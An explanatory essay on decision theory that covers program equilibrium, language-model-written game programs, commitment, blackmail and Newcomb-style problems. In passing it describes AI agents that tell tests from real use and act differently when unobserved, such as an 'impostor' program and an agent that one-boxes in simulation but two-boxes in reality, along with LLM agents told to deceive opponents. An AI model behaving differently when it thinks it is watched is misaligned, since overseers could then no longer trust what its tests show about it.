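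Nobody knows what DupocBot does against DBot or EBot. DBot, for example, cooperates with DupocBot because DupocBot defects against DefectBot. To prove that DBot cooperates, DupocBot has to prove that its own search for a proof of DefectBot's cooperation would fail. That proof may exceed DupocBot's length limit. Whether it does depends on an open question in logic about how long it takes to prove that a set of axioms has no short contradictions.

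Duclaux and colleagues first assumed that the proof would be too long, so DupocBot defects in both pairings. They then repeated the analysis with the opposite assumption, so both pairings end in mutual cooperation. There were now five groups of equilibria, and 959 of the 1,000 populations reached full cooperation. The other 41 were still stuck in mutual defection when the simulation ended, whereas cooperation had been universal under the first assumption.

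### How much do programs need to know?

AI systems seldom have complete access to each other's code, so Duclaux and colleagues also studied programs with partial information. In this version, each program receives a probability for each of the eight programs it might be facing, with more weight on those that resemble its real opponent. Transparency, t, is the share of the uncertainty about the opponent that this information removes on average:

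t = 1 − (uncertainty left) / (uncertainty at the start)

With eight equally likely opponents, uncertainty starts at 3 bits. A transparency of 0.48 leaves about 1.56 bits, roughly the same as not knowing which of three equally likely opponents you face.

Each program also has a caution level. At a level of 0.8, it cooperates only if there is at least an 80% chance that its opponent is one it would cooperate with under full information. Duclaux and colleagues tried two kinds of information. Behavioural information makes it hard to tell apart programs that act alike, and syntactic information makes it hard to tell apart programs with similar code. The table shows the lowest transparency at which they found a fully cooperative equilibrium:

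| Caution level | Behavioural information | Syntactic information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Cooperation appears abruptly at each threshold. With behavioural information and a caution level of 0.8, mutual defection is the only equilibrium outcome at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appears and every simulated population reaches it. Below the thresholds, populations almost always end in mutual defection, although in a few narrow ranges they cycle endlessly and cooperate about 20% of the time. Programs that require certainty cooperate only under full transparency.

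These figures are based on the assumption that DupocBot can't find the disputed proofs. If it can, full cooperation still emerges at high transparency. But when programs are very cautious, full cooperation is also possible in some ranges of low transparency, then disappears before returning as transparency rises, so there is no single threshold.

The eight programs don't include an impostor, such as a program that looks almost exactly like DupocBot but defects, so the numbers shouldn't be read as estimates for real AI systems. Duclaux and colleagues prove that impostors can eliminate the benefit of transparency. If each player can always replace their program with one that looks the same to the opponent but makes a different move, stable program choices lead only to the stable outcomes of the ordinary game, which in the prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection. A program that can tell its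 opponent's tests from the real game can be an impostor of this kind, like the AI model in the earlier discussion of testing.

### Programs written by language models

Researchers wrote the programs described so far in order to prove things about them. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, whose SPARC benchmark measures how well language models predict a program's behaviour, also had models write programs to play against each other. Two agents, both running the model Kimi K2, played ten matches. Between matches, each agent saw the code its opponent had just used and then wrote a new Python program. The programs could also read each other's code during a match.

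Each match consisted of ten rounds of either the prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, or the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. A player gains a point for picking up a coin of their own colour but loses two points whenever the opponent picks up one of that colour, so taking the other player's coins counts as defecting.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave the agents three different sets of instructions, and another model, GPT-4o, classified the tactics in their programs. They then used the average payoffs to simulate a population in which the more successful types spread:

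| Agent type | Instructions | Typical tactics | Simulated evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff-maximising | Get the highest score | A mixture of exploitation and defence | Takes over in the Coin Game |
| Cooperative | Get a high score without deceiving or exploiting the opponent | Defence, and sometimes copying the opponent's code | Can be stable in the prisoner's dilemma |
| Deceptive | Use deception where it helps | Attempts at exploitation, and feints | Can be stable in the prisoner's dilemma |

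Cooperative, deceptive and payoff-maximising agents all generally did best against cooperative agents. The deceptive and payoff-maximising agents exploited the cooperative ones somewhat, but not severely, and the deceptive agents never did much better than their opponents. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population could end up either cooperative or deceptive depending on where it started. In the Coin Game, both types died out.

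This is only weak evidence that reading code leads to cooperation. The programs used their opponent's code most in the first match, and much less after that. In the prisoner's dilemma they also became simpler, and many ended up as variants of tit for tat. Tit for tat needs only the opponent's previous moves, so in a ten-round match it can work between programs that can't read each other's code. The agents did respond to each other's strategies, but mostly by rewriting their programs between matches. Kimi K2 is also well behind current models.

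Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner cite Hutter's *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020) as showing that transparent reinforcement learning agents, which adjust their behaviour to increase their reward, don't learn to cooperate. That is only half of what Hutter found. He had pairs of agents repeatedly play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 40, 30, 10 and 0. Each agent could predict how the other would respond to it, and adjusted its strategy after every game. As in Oesterheld's program, each agent sometimes had to act without predicting, so that the chain of predictions would end.

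The simplest agents, which treated their opponent's strategy as fixed, learned to defect. Their cooperation broke down even when Hutter started them off with a strategy close to Oesterheld's program. Against an opponent that usually copies you, cooperating every time scores slightly higher than checking first, because checking sometimes sets off needless retaliation. The agents therefore checked less and less, until opponents could do better by defecting against them.

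Hutter's other agents took into account how their own strategy would affect what the opponent learned. They reached almost complete cooperation, with average payoffs of 29.2 and 28.7, compared with 30 for full mutual cooperation. They did less well in chicken, a game in which each driver wants the other to swerve. An agent could sometimes manoeuvre its opponent into swerving, but when both tried this they could crash.

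### Does this give FDT an advantage?

Barasz and colleagues say that alternatives to CDT and EDT inspired their work, and they compare the exchange of source code to Newcomb's problem. But they say their theorems show only that a more advanced approach to decision theory is possible, not that it is practical. They answer "no, not yet" to the question of whether intelligent, rational agents would cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, because their set-up assumes perfectly reliable code exchange and possibly enormous amounts of computation.

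The theorems also don't require anyone to follow FDT. Suppose an engineer who follows CDT has to submit one of four programs, with the payoffs that Duclaux and colleagues use and no limit on the length of proofs. The table shows what she gets against each program the other side might submit:

| Her program | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
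| DefectBot | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| FairBot | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

PrudentBot does at least as well as every alternative in every column, so an engineer who follows CDT will submit it if she thinks the other side might submit any of the four programs. If the other engineer reasons the same way, both get 2. Each engineer's choice causally affects the other program's move, because that program reads the code she submits. The engineers therefore don't need to be copies of each other or think that their choices are correlated.

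PrudentBot doesn't win so easily in general. Someone could submit a program that cooperates with everything except PrudentBot. Duclaux and colleagues also couldn't settle whether two PrudentBots cooperate when proofs have a maximum length. But an FDT engineer would face these problems too.

FDT could help two engineers choose between equilibria. If each is sure the other will submit DefectBot, CDT gives them no reason to submit anything else. Two FDT engineers who know they reason identically can rule this out, because they know they will submit the same program and would prefer a cooperative one. However, engineers with that much in common could cooperate without reading any code. The simulated populations in Duclaux and colleagues' study reached cooperation without such reasoning, just because successful programs spread.

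The gain comes from two features of the set-up, transparency and binding code. If the programs can't read each other, submitting a program is no different from choosing a move. If a player can replace its program after the exchange, the opponent learns nothing from reading the original. People already use conditional commitments with both features, such as the legal contracts and price-matching promises by shops mentioned in *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*. A shop doesn't need FDT to see why a price-matching promise might discourage a rival from cutting prices.

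FDT has a clearer advantage when the agent is itself the program and decides after its opponent has received its code. Suppose a CDT agent meets FairBot. The agent reasons that FairBot's code is already fixed, so nothing it does now can change FairBot's move, and it defects. FairBot can't prove that the agent will cooperate, so it defects too, and both get 0. An FDT agent recognises that FairBot's move depends on the output of the agent's own decision function, so it cooperates. If the agent's reasoning is simple enough for FairBot to prove this, both get 2. The CDT agent could also have got 2 by arranging for a program like FairBot to play in its place, but only before FairBot read its code.

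## Can a causal reasoner get the same gains by committing in advance?

The CDT agent that met FairBot got nothing because it faced the problem too late. CDT itself recommends preparing for such meetings, since an agent can cause a favorable prediction by acting before the predictor examines it. In Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent that binds itself to one-boxing before the examination raises its average winnings from $11,000 to $990,000, so it should be willing to pay up to $979,000 for a way to bind itself.

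Some commitments change what the agent will later gain from each act. A large enough contractual penalty or a valuable reputation can make keeping a promise the better choice when the time comes. Other commitments change who or what makes the choice. The agent can delegate the decision to a trustee or a simpler program, or rewrite its own code so that it will one-box even if it would otherwise have preferred to two-box.

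### What a binding promise is worth

In Parfit's hitchhiker, the agent needs to convince the driver that she will pay the $1,000 on arrival. Before the driver decides, she could commit to paying by signing a contract that the driver can check, in which case the driver always takes her. Or she could commit privately, for example by taking a drug that makes her keep her word, but the driver would still have to judge her by her face. The table compares the average losses if committing is free and if it costs $500.

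| Commitment available | CDT agent's loss | FDT agent's loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | $990,000 | $10,990 |
| Private, free | $10,990 | $10,990 |
| Private, $500 | $11,490 | $10,990 |
| Contract, free | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Contract, $500 | $1,500 | $1,500 |

The FDT agent would pay the driver without the drug, so she saves the $500. But FDT doesn't help her prove that she will pay, so she has as much reason as the CDT agent to sign the contract, which removes the 1% chance that the driver misjudges her. She would sign at any price up to $9,990.

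A CDT agent may pay for protection against its own later choice even when the prediction is already fixed. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer described such a case in 2021. A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and a buyer may buy one or neither. The seller has already put $3 in each box she predicted he wouldn't buy, and she is right 75% of the time. A CDT buyer reasons that at least one box contains $3, so one of them has at least a 50% chance of containing it and is worth at least $1.50. He buys that box, but the box he chooses contains money only 25% of the time, so he loses 25 cents on average. If, the day before, someone offers to bar him from the sale for 20 cents, he accepts because he can foresee the loss. An FDT buyer who knows that the prediction depends on her own decision function spends nothing.

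### The agent that CDT would turn itself into

Committing separately for each predictor would be laborious, and the agent might not foresee every predictor. A CDT agent that can rewrite its own code could adopt a general rule instead. Rewriting is an act, so a CDT agent values it only for its effects. The new agent should therefore take a prediction into account if the rewrite helped cause it and ignore it otherwise. Logical decision theorists call this agent "Son of CDT".

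*Son of CDT*, an article on the explanatory site Arbital, applies this rule to Newcomb's problem. The successor takes one box if the predictor examines the successor itself, but takes both if she predicted its choice by examining the original CDT agent. Any further agents that the successor builds will use the same moment as their cutoff.

Whether committing in advance helps a causal reasoner depends on whether the commitment can affect the prediction, not just on whether it comes first. Suppose the predictor copies the agent's code on Monday, the agent rewrites itself on Tuesday, and the predictor uses Monday's copy to fill the boxes on Wednesday. The rewritten agent takes both boxes, even though it changed its code before the prediction was made. According to a comment on the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's essay *Can you control the past?*, this holds even if the predictor could foresee the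 rewrite.

The same rule applies to copies. A CDT agent that expects someone to duplicate it has a causal reason to become cooperative first, because the duplicate will inherit the change. If the duplicate already exists, rewriting one of them does nothing to the other. With the payoffs used earlier, the results are:

| Situation | Son of CDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor examines the new code | $990,000 | $990,000 |
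| Predictor examines the old code | $11,000 | $990,000 |
| Twin copied after the rewrite | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Twin copied before the rewrite | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |

In the last row, both twins may rewrite themselves in exactly the same way and still defect against each other.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes a blackmail case in which this gap does more harm. A researcher has an AI agent's original source code and will blackmail the agent only if the code shows that it will pay. The agent can rewrite itself before she decides. A CDT agent reasons that she is studying the old code, so adopting a policy of refusing won't affect her decision and will only make things worse if she does blackmail it. It leaves itself unchanged, the researcher predicts this and blackmails it, and it pays. A different agent could reason that the researcher's model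 of it will reach the same conclusion it reaches now, so if it decides to refuse, she will foresee that and not blackmail it. Soares and Fallenstein say EDT agents have similar trouble when they rewrite themselves.

These losses are easier to imagine for AI agents than for people, because a developer may keep earlier versions of a model and others may have studied them. But the developer can also make commitments that the agent can't. One instance of a model can't retrain another instance that works for a different customer. The developer trains both, so even a developer who follows CDT can make them cooperate if she wants both customers to do well. FDT could still give an advantage if the customers chose their agents' strategies separately, or if two developers had independently built agents that reason alike.

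### Judging the agent and the act separately

MacAskill thinks we can explain the value of commitment without changing decision theory. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, he proposes using CDT to assess everything that has consequences, including acts, characters, dispositions and rules. On this "global" version of CDT, defecting may be the right act in a prisoner's dilemma even though it is right to be the sort of person who cooperates. That could be true if the dilemma will recur, if past cooperation brings new opportunities, or if other people can tell what sort of person you are. He says the same about blackmail and Parfit's hitchhiker.

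He thinks the disposition is rational but sometimes produces an irrational act, so no single thing is both rational and irrational. In *Newcomb University*, Elga considers a similar defence of an imaginary causal reasoner called Causey, who works among devices that keep giving him electric shocks. Everyone can agree that Causey would benefit from becoming the sort of person who leaves the devices alone. A causal theorist can accept that it may be fair to criticise him for not changing, but deny that this counts against CDT.

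Gauthier started from similar premises but argued in 1986 that a person should choose the disposition that would bring her the most utility. He compared "straightforward maximisers", who defect whenever it pays, with "constrained maximisers", who cooperate with people they recognise as cooperative. His argument requires people to be translucent, so that becoming cooperative causes others to treat them differently.

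Let r be the share of constrained maximisers in the population. When two of them meet, let p be the chance that they recognise each other and cooperate, and assume that they both defect otherwise. Let q be the chance that a constrained maximiser mistakes a straightforward one for a cooperator and gets exploited. The cooperative disposition then pays better if

p / q > (T − P) / (R − P) + ((1 − r) / r) × (P − S) / (R − P)

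With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the right-hand side is 2.5 when half the population is cooperative and 6.5 when only a tenth is. If cooperators are half the population and recognise each other 80% of the time, they do better than defectors as long as defectors fool them less than 32% of the time. As r, the cooperative share of the population, approaches zero, the requirement becomes impossible to meet unless defectors never fool cooperators, because cooperators have almost no one to cooperate with.

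A causal theorist can accept this much, but Gauthier also held that if it is rational to adopt a disposition, it is rational to act on it, even when defecting would benefit the agent more at the time. MacAskill rejects that inference. Andreou, in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, surveys arguments for it, including one that a rational agent may follow a beneficial way of deliberating even when it leads her to choose against her present preferences.

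If the agent really has acquired the disposition, she will behave the same way whether MacAskill or Gauthier is right. They would disagree about an agent who could still drop the disposition after the driver has brought her to the city. MacAskill could say that dropping it then would be right, and Gauthier would say that she should pay.

### Could the agent be the simulation?

Some causal reasoners would one-box without committing to anything in advance. Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, suggests that to foresee your choice reliably, a predictor would need to simulate you in so much detail that the simulation was effectively another copy of you. You would then have to consider that you might be the copy. If you are, your choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty, in the ordinary sense of "causes".

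Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, work through the numbers. If the agent thinks it is equally likely to be real or simulated, its expected gain from one-boxing is

0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = $499,500

Just over a 0.1% chance of being the simulation is enough, as it was for the AI model that couldn't tell a test from real use.

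The predictor doesn't have to run a simulation every time. One who is right 75% of the time might toss a coin, decide at random whether to fill the box on heads, and simulate the agent on tails. Philosophers disagree about what probability the agent should then give to being the simulation, but it should take one box on either of the usual answers. If it gives heads and tails equal weight and divides the weight for tails between the real agent and the simulated one, the probability is one quarter. If it gives equal weight to the three positions it might be in, the probability is one third.

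The argument also works in some cases that seemed to require updatelessness. If the driver simulated the hitchhiker's arrival in the city, an agent who finds herself in the city may be in that simulation, and paying may cause her rescue. In counterfactual mugging, suppose the predictor simulates the agent only when the coin lands tails. An agent who sees heads and is asked for $100 is then either the real agent after the coin landed heads or a simulation run after it landed tails. If these are equally likely, paying is worth 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950 more than refusing, the same advantage that a policy of paying had before the toss. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, a post on LessWrong, reaches the same conclusion with a prize of $1,000,000.

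That post acknowledges that the argument depends on what the simulated agent wants. An agent that cares only about its own experience has no reason to earn money for someone else. A developer could address this by building an agent that cares about the real outcome whether or not it is being simulated.

A more serious limitation is that the predictor must simulate the agent or do something close to it. The LessWrong post argues that any reliable predictor would have to, since otherwise an agent could base its choice on some internal process that the predictor couldn't follow. Neal agrees about nearly perfect predictors. He thinks a CDT agent should one-box against them, and that it might do best to choose at random if the simulations are unreliable and the predictor runs several. But the predictors in his realistic Newcomb problems use statistical patterns instead of simulations, and a CDT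 agent takes both boxes against them. FDT gains nothing against a predictor that uses only cues such as nationality, but it does gain against one like FairBot, which reasons about the agent's code without running it.

The argument doesn't help much with twins either. Suppose two instances of a model represent different customers in a prisoner's dilemma, and each can read in its prompt which customer it serves. Neither instance is a simulation run to predict the other. Cooperating can only benefit the other instance's customer, so a CDT agent will defect if it cares only about its own customer.

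Cooper and colleagues ask whether an agent could treat itself as simulated anyway, because anything that behaves exactly like the agent might as well be a copy of it. They show that an agent can often choose beliefs about where it might be that make CDT permit the policy with the best average result. This works if the predictor's or twin's behaviour changes smoothly with the agent's policy. In some cases where that behaviour jumps, no reasonable beliefs of this kind are enough.

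Even when CDT permits the best policy, it may also permit a worse one. Suppose a predictor runs two simulations of an agent and fills the opaque box only if both take one box. Under CDT, an agent that expects all its counterparts to one-box should one-box too, because its choice may decide whether the box is full. But if it expects them to two-box, it should take both boxes, because one-boxing can't fill the opaque one. An FDT agent chooses the policy for all of them, so it avoids the outcome where they all two-box.

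The simulation argument can also reduce the losses from predictions based on an agent's old code. If the predictor runs Monday's copy forward to Tuesday, when the agent decides whether to rewrite itself, the agent making that decision might be the copy. It then has a causal reason to adopt a policy that also responds to predictions made from its old code. The researcher in Soares and Fallenstein's blackmail case could avoid giving the agent this reason by analysing the code instead of running it.

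### Commitment theory and pragmatic FDT

Two posts from July 2026 try to keep most of FDT's practical advice while giving up its more disputed claims. Schmied does this with "the great commitment", a decision to do, from now on, whatever it would have been good to have committed to. He leaves open which situations this covers and how, and calls the work of finding out "commitment theory". The theory replaces updatelessness but doesn't settle whether an agent should judge its policies by their causal effects or by what they are evidence for.

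A general commitment is meant to cover dilemmas the agent never foresaw. Schmied thinks MacAskill's global CDT can't always cover them. Suppose the predictor in counterfactual mugging uses a distant digit of pi instead of a coin, and the agent hasn't considered such a game before learning that the digit is unfavorable to her. She no longer has a causal reason to acquire a disposition to pay. The great commitment can still require her to pay, if she would have agreed to that before she knew the digit.

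Yudkowsky objected in a comment that a CDT agent who makes the great commitment becomes Son of CDT, not an FDT agent, and loses races to commit first (discussed in the next section). Schmied replied that this hardly matters for people, because nobody has modelled their earlier selves closely enough to make a difference. That seems right about people, but the reply is less reassuring about software whose earlier versions still exist.

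Other readers doubted that they could keep such a commitment. One would give up a few hundred dollars to honor a past self's decision, but would not burn to death for it. An agent that announces a policy may therefore not carry it out. Human beings can't simply rewrite themselves, and a developer who trains an AI system to follow a policy has to check that the training worked.

The other post, published five days before Schmied's, describes how a pragmatic FDT agent, which departs from CDT only when it finds a match worth exploiting, behaves as the predictor improves. If the predictor knows only the agent's nationality, the agent takes both boxes. It usually does the same against a perceptive person who relies on gut feeling. If the predictor runs a full simulation, the agent takes one box, unless it can tell whether it is being simulated, in which case it takes one box in the simulation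 and both in reality. MacAskill had objected that FDT's advice would switch abruptly somewhere along such a scale. According to the post, the advice does switch, at the points where the agent's choice starts or stops giving it something to exploit.

The post also argues that many predictors are best understood as players in a game. The driver in Parfit's hitchhiker and the blackmailer both consider what the agent would do in a situation that may never arise. People make the same kind of prediction in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. A player who rejects a low offer loses money, but proposers who expect rejection make better offers. Similarly, an agent who refuses to pay a blackmailer may suffer the threatened harm, but blackmailers who expect refusal have less reason to make threats.

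In 2017, an unnamed correspondent made Soares a similar suggestion, in an exchange that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published as *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent*. The correspondent expected game theorists to get the right answers once the problems were properly specified. Soares replied that standard game theory still recommends defecting in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, whereas two agents who know that they both follow FDT will cooperate. His point is that a game between a driver and a passenger can explain why the passenger would want to commit, but not why twins who can't influence each other should cooperate.

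### Is the dispute about conduct or about the word "rational"?

If a predictor will examine the finished agent, the two sides mostly disagree about what to call rational. Causal theorists can build an agent that one-boxes, pays the driver and refuses blackmail, and still hold that some of those acts are irrational. Easwaran, a philosopher who has written about FDT, suggested in a comment to Schmied that CDT correctly describes the rational act and FDT the rational algorithm. Schmied offered Wei Dai a similar compromise in the comments on *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory*, saying that rationality might have two facets. Yudkowsky rejects this division, and Dai had doubts about it.

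The two sides would still build somewhat different systems. Yudkowsky and Soares want agents that respond to logical dependence wherever it occurs. MacAskill expects the best decision procedure for an AI to be messier than any of the standard theories. Schwarz writes in *On Functional Decision Theory* that he would build a CDT agent that cares about others, at least for a world like ours. That agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks the situation practically never arises. Unlike Son of CDT, it would cooperate with a twin that already existed. But it would be a poor choice for a customer who wanted an agent to pursue only the customer's interests.

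The designs behave differently when the prediction or the copy doesn't depend causally on the designer's choice. Suppose two developers at separate companies each build an agent for a single prisoner's dilemma, and neither agent can learn anything about the other. A selfish developer who follows CDT builds an agent that defects, because her design can't affect her rival's. Two FDT developers who know they reason alike build agents that cooperate, and each gets $1,000,000 instead of $1,000. If one of them is wrong about the other, her agent cooperates with a defector and gets nothing.

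## When do logical decision theories leave an agent worse off?

Yudkowsky and Soares count resistance to extortion among FDT's main benefits. In their mechanical blackmail case, a program will publish a secret, costing the agent and the blackmailer $1,000,000 each, unless the agent pays the blackmailer $1,000. CDT and EDT agents pay, while an FDT agent refuses. Because publication would hurt the blackmailer too, she doesn't run the program against an agent she expects to refuse.

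Refusing protects the agent only from blackmailers who predict it. Suppose a share s of blackmailers run the program without predicting anything, perhaps because they set it to run automatically before they knew who their target would be. The rest predict perfectly. An agent that always pays loses $1,000 to each blackmailer. An agent that always refuses loses $1,000,000 to each non-predicting blackmailer and nothing to the others, so refusing is better only if

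s × 1,000,000 < 1,000

Refusing therefore costs less than paying only if s, the share of blackmailers who don't predict, is below 0.1%. If s is 1%, refusing costs $10,000 on average, compared with $1,000 for paying. If the predictors mistake refusers for payers 0.09% of the time, s must be below about 0.01%.

Refusing blackmail is the better policy unless the share of blackmailers who don't predict the agent's response exceeds the demand divided by the threatened loss. Refusing is therefore much safer when the demand is large relative to the loss. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, a researcher demands $100 million from an AI agent that trades shares, and threatens it with a market crash that would cost it $150 million. The agent does better by refusing unless more than two-thirds of such blackmailers make the threat without predicting whether it will pay.

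FDT tells an agent to pay the $1,000 if it knows that the blackmailer made no prediction, because the threat then doesn't depend on its decision function. But the agent may not know whether the blackmailer made one. If its policy is to refuse, any letter it receives must have come from someone who predicted wrongly or not at all, because accurate predictors don't write to refusers. Refusing then costs the agent $1,000,000, and it's too late to deter the sender. However, if the agent paid everyone who could show that they had made no prediction, blackmailers would have a reason to stop predicting.

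How many people would make threats blindly depends on how much they lose when a target refuses. The blackmailer in the original case gains $1,000 if a target pays and loses $1,000,000 if the target refuses, so she would need more than 99.9% of her targets to pay in order to profit. A criminal who gains the same amount but loses only $10 on a refusal needs about 1% to pay. A policy of refusal therefore works well against people who have something to lose and have studied the agent, but badly against people who lose little from a refusal and send threats to everyone.

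EDT has a weakness here that CDT and FDT don't share. It pays up in the termite case, which is known as XOR blackmail. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* has an earlier version with larger sums. An agent that trades shares thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and an honest researcher who knows the truth asks for $100 million under the same rule as the termite letter. An EDT agent pays, so it gets the letter whenever there is no scandal, and loses an average of

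0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = $100.2 million

CDT and FDT agents refuse and lose an average of $0.6 million, all from the scandal itself. Updateless EDT agents also refuse, because a policy of refusing such letters is not evidence of a scandal.

### One causal agent among 99 logical ones

Logical agents can also score lower than a CDT agent because they cooperate. Arbital's *99LDT x 1CDT oneshot PD tournament as arguable counterexample* discusses Wei Dai's hypothetical tournament of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas between 99 logical agents and one CDT agent. Each agent plays each of the others once without knowing which kind it is facing, and the payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0. The logical agents know that they will all make the same choice, so they cooperate. Each scores 2 against the 98 other logical agents and 0 against the CDT agent, for a total of 196. The CDT agent defects against everyone and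 scores 99 × 3 = 297.

The logical agents would still be worse off if they defected, since everyone would then score 99. With these payoffs, an agent that cooperates instead of defecting gains 1 point against each opponent whose choice always matches its own, because both get 2 instead of 1. It loses 1 point against every other opponent, whatever that opponent does. Cooperating therefore lowers an agent's total score when fewer than half of its opponents always match its choice.

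| Agents in the tournament | Score of each logical agent | Score of each CDT agent |
|---|---|---|
| 100 logical | 198 | – |
| 99 logical, 1 CDT | 196 | 297 |
| 51 logical, 49 CDT | 100 | 201 |
| 50 logical, 50 CDT | 99 | 99 |
| 100 CDT | – | 99 |

If each agent has its own developer, who wants it to score as much as possible and knows what the others have built, developers of logical agents can have a reason to switch them to CDT. With 99 logical agents in the tournament, switching one would raise its score from 196 to 295. Switching would continue to raise an agent's score until only 51 logical agents were left. If one of those switched, the other 50 would start defecting and the switcher would score 99 instead of 100.

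A reader of Arbital's page replied that the logical agents aren't losing, because they do better than they would by defecting. That is right if the goal is a high score. If only the highest scorer wins a prize, the logical agents are guaranteed to lose to the CDT agent by cooperating, and their best option is to defect and tie with it.

Arbital offers two further replies. First, if the CDT agent were replaced with a logical agent whose algorithm was different enough that its choice was no longer correlated with the others', that agent would also defect and score 297. Unlike the CDT agent, it would also do well in Newcomb's problem. The CDT agent's advantage therefore comes from being different from the other agents, not from CDT itself. Second, all the developers can reason this way. If each makes her agent slightly different and each agent concludes that its choice is independent of the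 others', they all defect and score 99. A logical agent would have to consider whether the others are also deciding to be different.

The other reply is that the contest is unfair. Each logical agent faces 98 opponents whose choices match its own, while the CDT agent faces none, so the same act has different consequences for the two kinds of agent. Arbital illustrates this with a $20 bill in the street. Two days ago, a predictor bombed an orphanage if it predicted that the logical agent's algorithm would pick up the bill. The logical agent leaves the bill there. A CDT agent picks it up and laughs at the logical agent for passing up free money, because the CDT agent sees no difference between their situations.

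Arbital nevertheless concedes that the example technically refutes a claim often made for logical theories, that they do well in all the fair problems CDT handles and in others too. It also grants that the tournament looks like a natural situation. An agent may have to enter a contest even if it is unfair. The logical agents would do better if they could recognise the CDT agent. They could then defect against it alone, which would give each of them 197 points and leave the CDT agent with 99.

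### Giving way to a stubborn bargainer

Being able to predict an opponent doesn't always help. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* describes a game by Vladimir Slepnev in which a human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number they wrote in dollars. Otherwise, both get nothing. The UDT agent can simulate the human perfectly. The human can't simulate the agent, but she has heard that it is an excellent predictor, so she expects it to foresee her number and choose the best reply. She therefore writes 9, and the agent foresees this and writes 1, so she gets $9 and the agent gets $1.

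Soares and Fallenstein find it uncomfortable that the better predictor does so much worse. A CDT agent with the same predictive ability would also write 1, so CDT does no better than UDT here. But defenders of UDT had hoped it would do better than CDT against people who exploit an agent's willingness to adapt.

The agent could instead write 5 whatever the human does. Suppose a share s of opponents always write 9, and the rest work out how the agent will respond and write whatever pays them most. An agent that gives way gets 1 from everybody. An agent that insists on 5 gets 5 from the opponents who foresee this and nothing from the others. Insisting is better if

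5 × (1 − s) > 1

so it pays as long as fewer than 80% of opponents are stubborn. That is a far higher threshold than the 0.1% in the blackmail case, because a failed negotiation costs the agent only the dollar it would have got by giving way.

The result is different if the other players don't exploit agents that give way. *Funk-tunul’s Legacy; Or, The Legend of the Extortion War*, a short story, imagines a population of "ceedeetee" agents that split the ten units evenly until "9-bots" invade. A 9-bot always names 9, and a ceedeetee agent that meets one names 1, since the alternative is to get nothing. Let p be the ceedeetee share of the population. If agents meet at random, their average payoffs are

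Ceedeetee agents: 5p + 1 × (1 − p)

9-bots: 9p

The 9-bots earn more until p falls to one-fifth, when both types average 1.8. A ceedeetee agent called Funk-tunul then asks why ceedeetee agents put up with this extortion.

If all the ceedeetee agents started naming 5 against everyone, their average would fall from 1.8 to 1, but the 9-bots would earn nothing. If types then multiplied according to their earnings, the 9-bots would die out and the survivors would average 5. An agent that refuses alone also falls from 1.8 to 1, but it has almost no effect on the 9-bots. FDT gives agents a reason to refuse together if they know they reason alike. Until the 9-bots die out, however, the agents that refuse do worse than any agent that keeps giving way, which also benefits once the 9-bots are gone.

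### When an agent can simulate its predictor

The UDT agent in Slepnev's game treated the human's 9 as fixed because it had already worked out that number. The same thing can happen in a version of Newcomb's problem called "agent simulates predictor". Suppose the predictor has little computing power but reasons well about agents in general terms, while the agent has a computer large enough to simulate her. The agent runs the simulation, learns whether the opaque box is full, and then sees no reason to leave the other box behind. The predictor can foresee this without running the agent, so she leaves the opaque box empty. The agent gets $1,000, whereas one with a slower computer might have taken only the opaque box and got $1,000,000.

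*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* works through this with an agent that chooses by searching for proofs. The agent looks for a proof that one of its acts would bring it $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000 and then $0, and it performs the act in the first proof it finds. The predictor searches for a proof of what the agent will do. One of them uses Peano arithmetic, the axioms that FairBot used, with no limit on the length of proofs. The other uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, but considers only proofs up to a certain length. ZFC is the stronger system and can prove that whatever Peano arithmetic proves about these programs is true.

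If the agent has the stronger axioms, it can prove that it will take one box if and only if the predictor finds a proof that it will. It therefore proves that taking one box brings $1,000,000, and it can't prove that any act brings more. So it takes one box, which the predictor has filled, and gets the $1,000,000.

If the agent has more computing power but weaker axioms, the argument goes differently:

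1. The predictor's search is finite, so the agent can follow every step and prove what she concluded.
2. If she filled the box, the agent proves that taking both boxes brings $1,001,000, and takes both.
3. If she left it empty, the agent proves that taking both brings $1,000. It finds no proof of anything better, so it takes both again.
4. The predictor can prove all of this with a short proof in ZFC, so she leaves the box empty.

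A commenter on the post suggested that this agent may be right to take both boxes. It can't prove from its axioms that the predictor's axioms are consistent, so it has no guarantee that she predicts correctly. The commenter was still troubled that the agent proves that taking one box would bring $0 but can't prove that it would bring $1,000,000.

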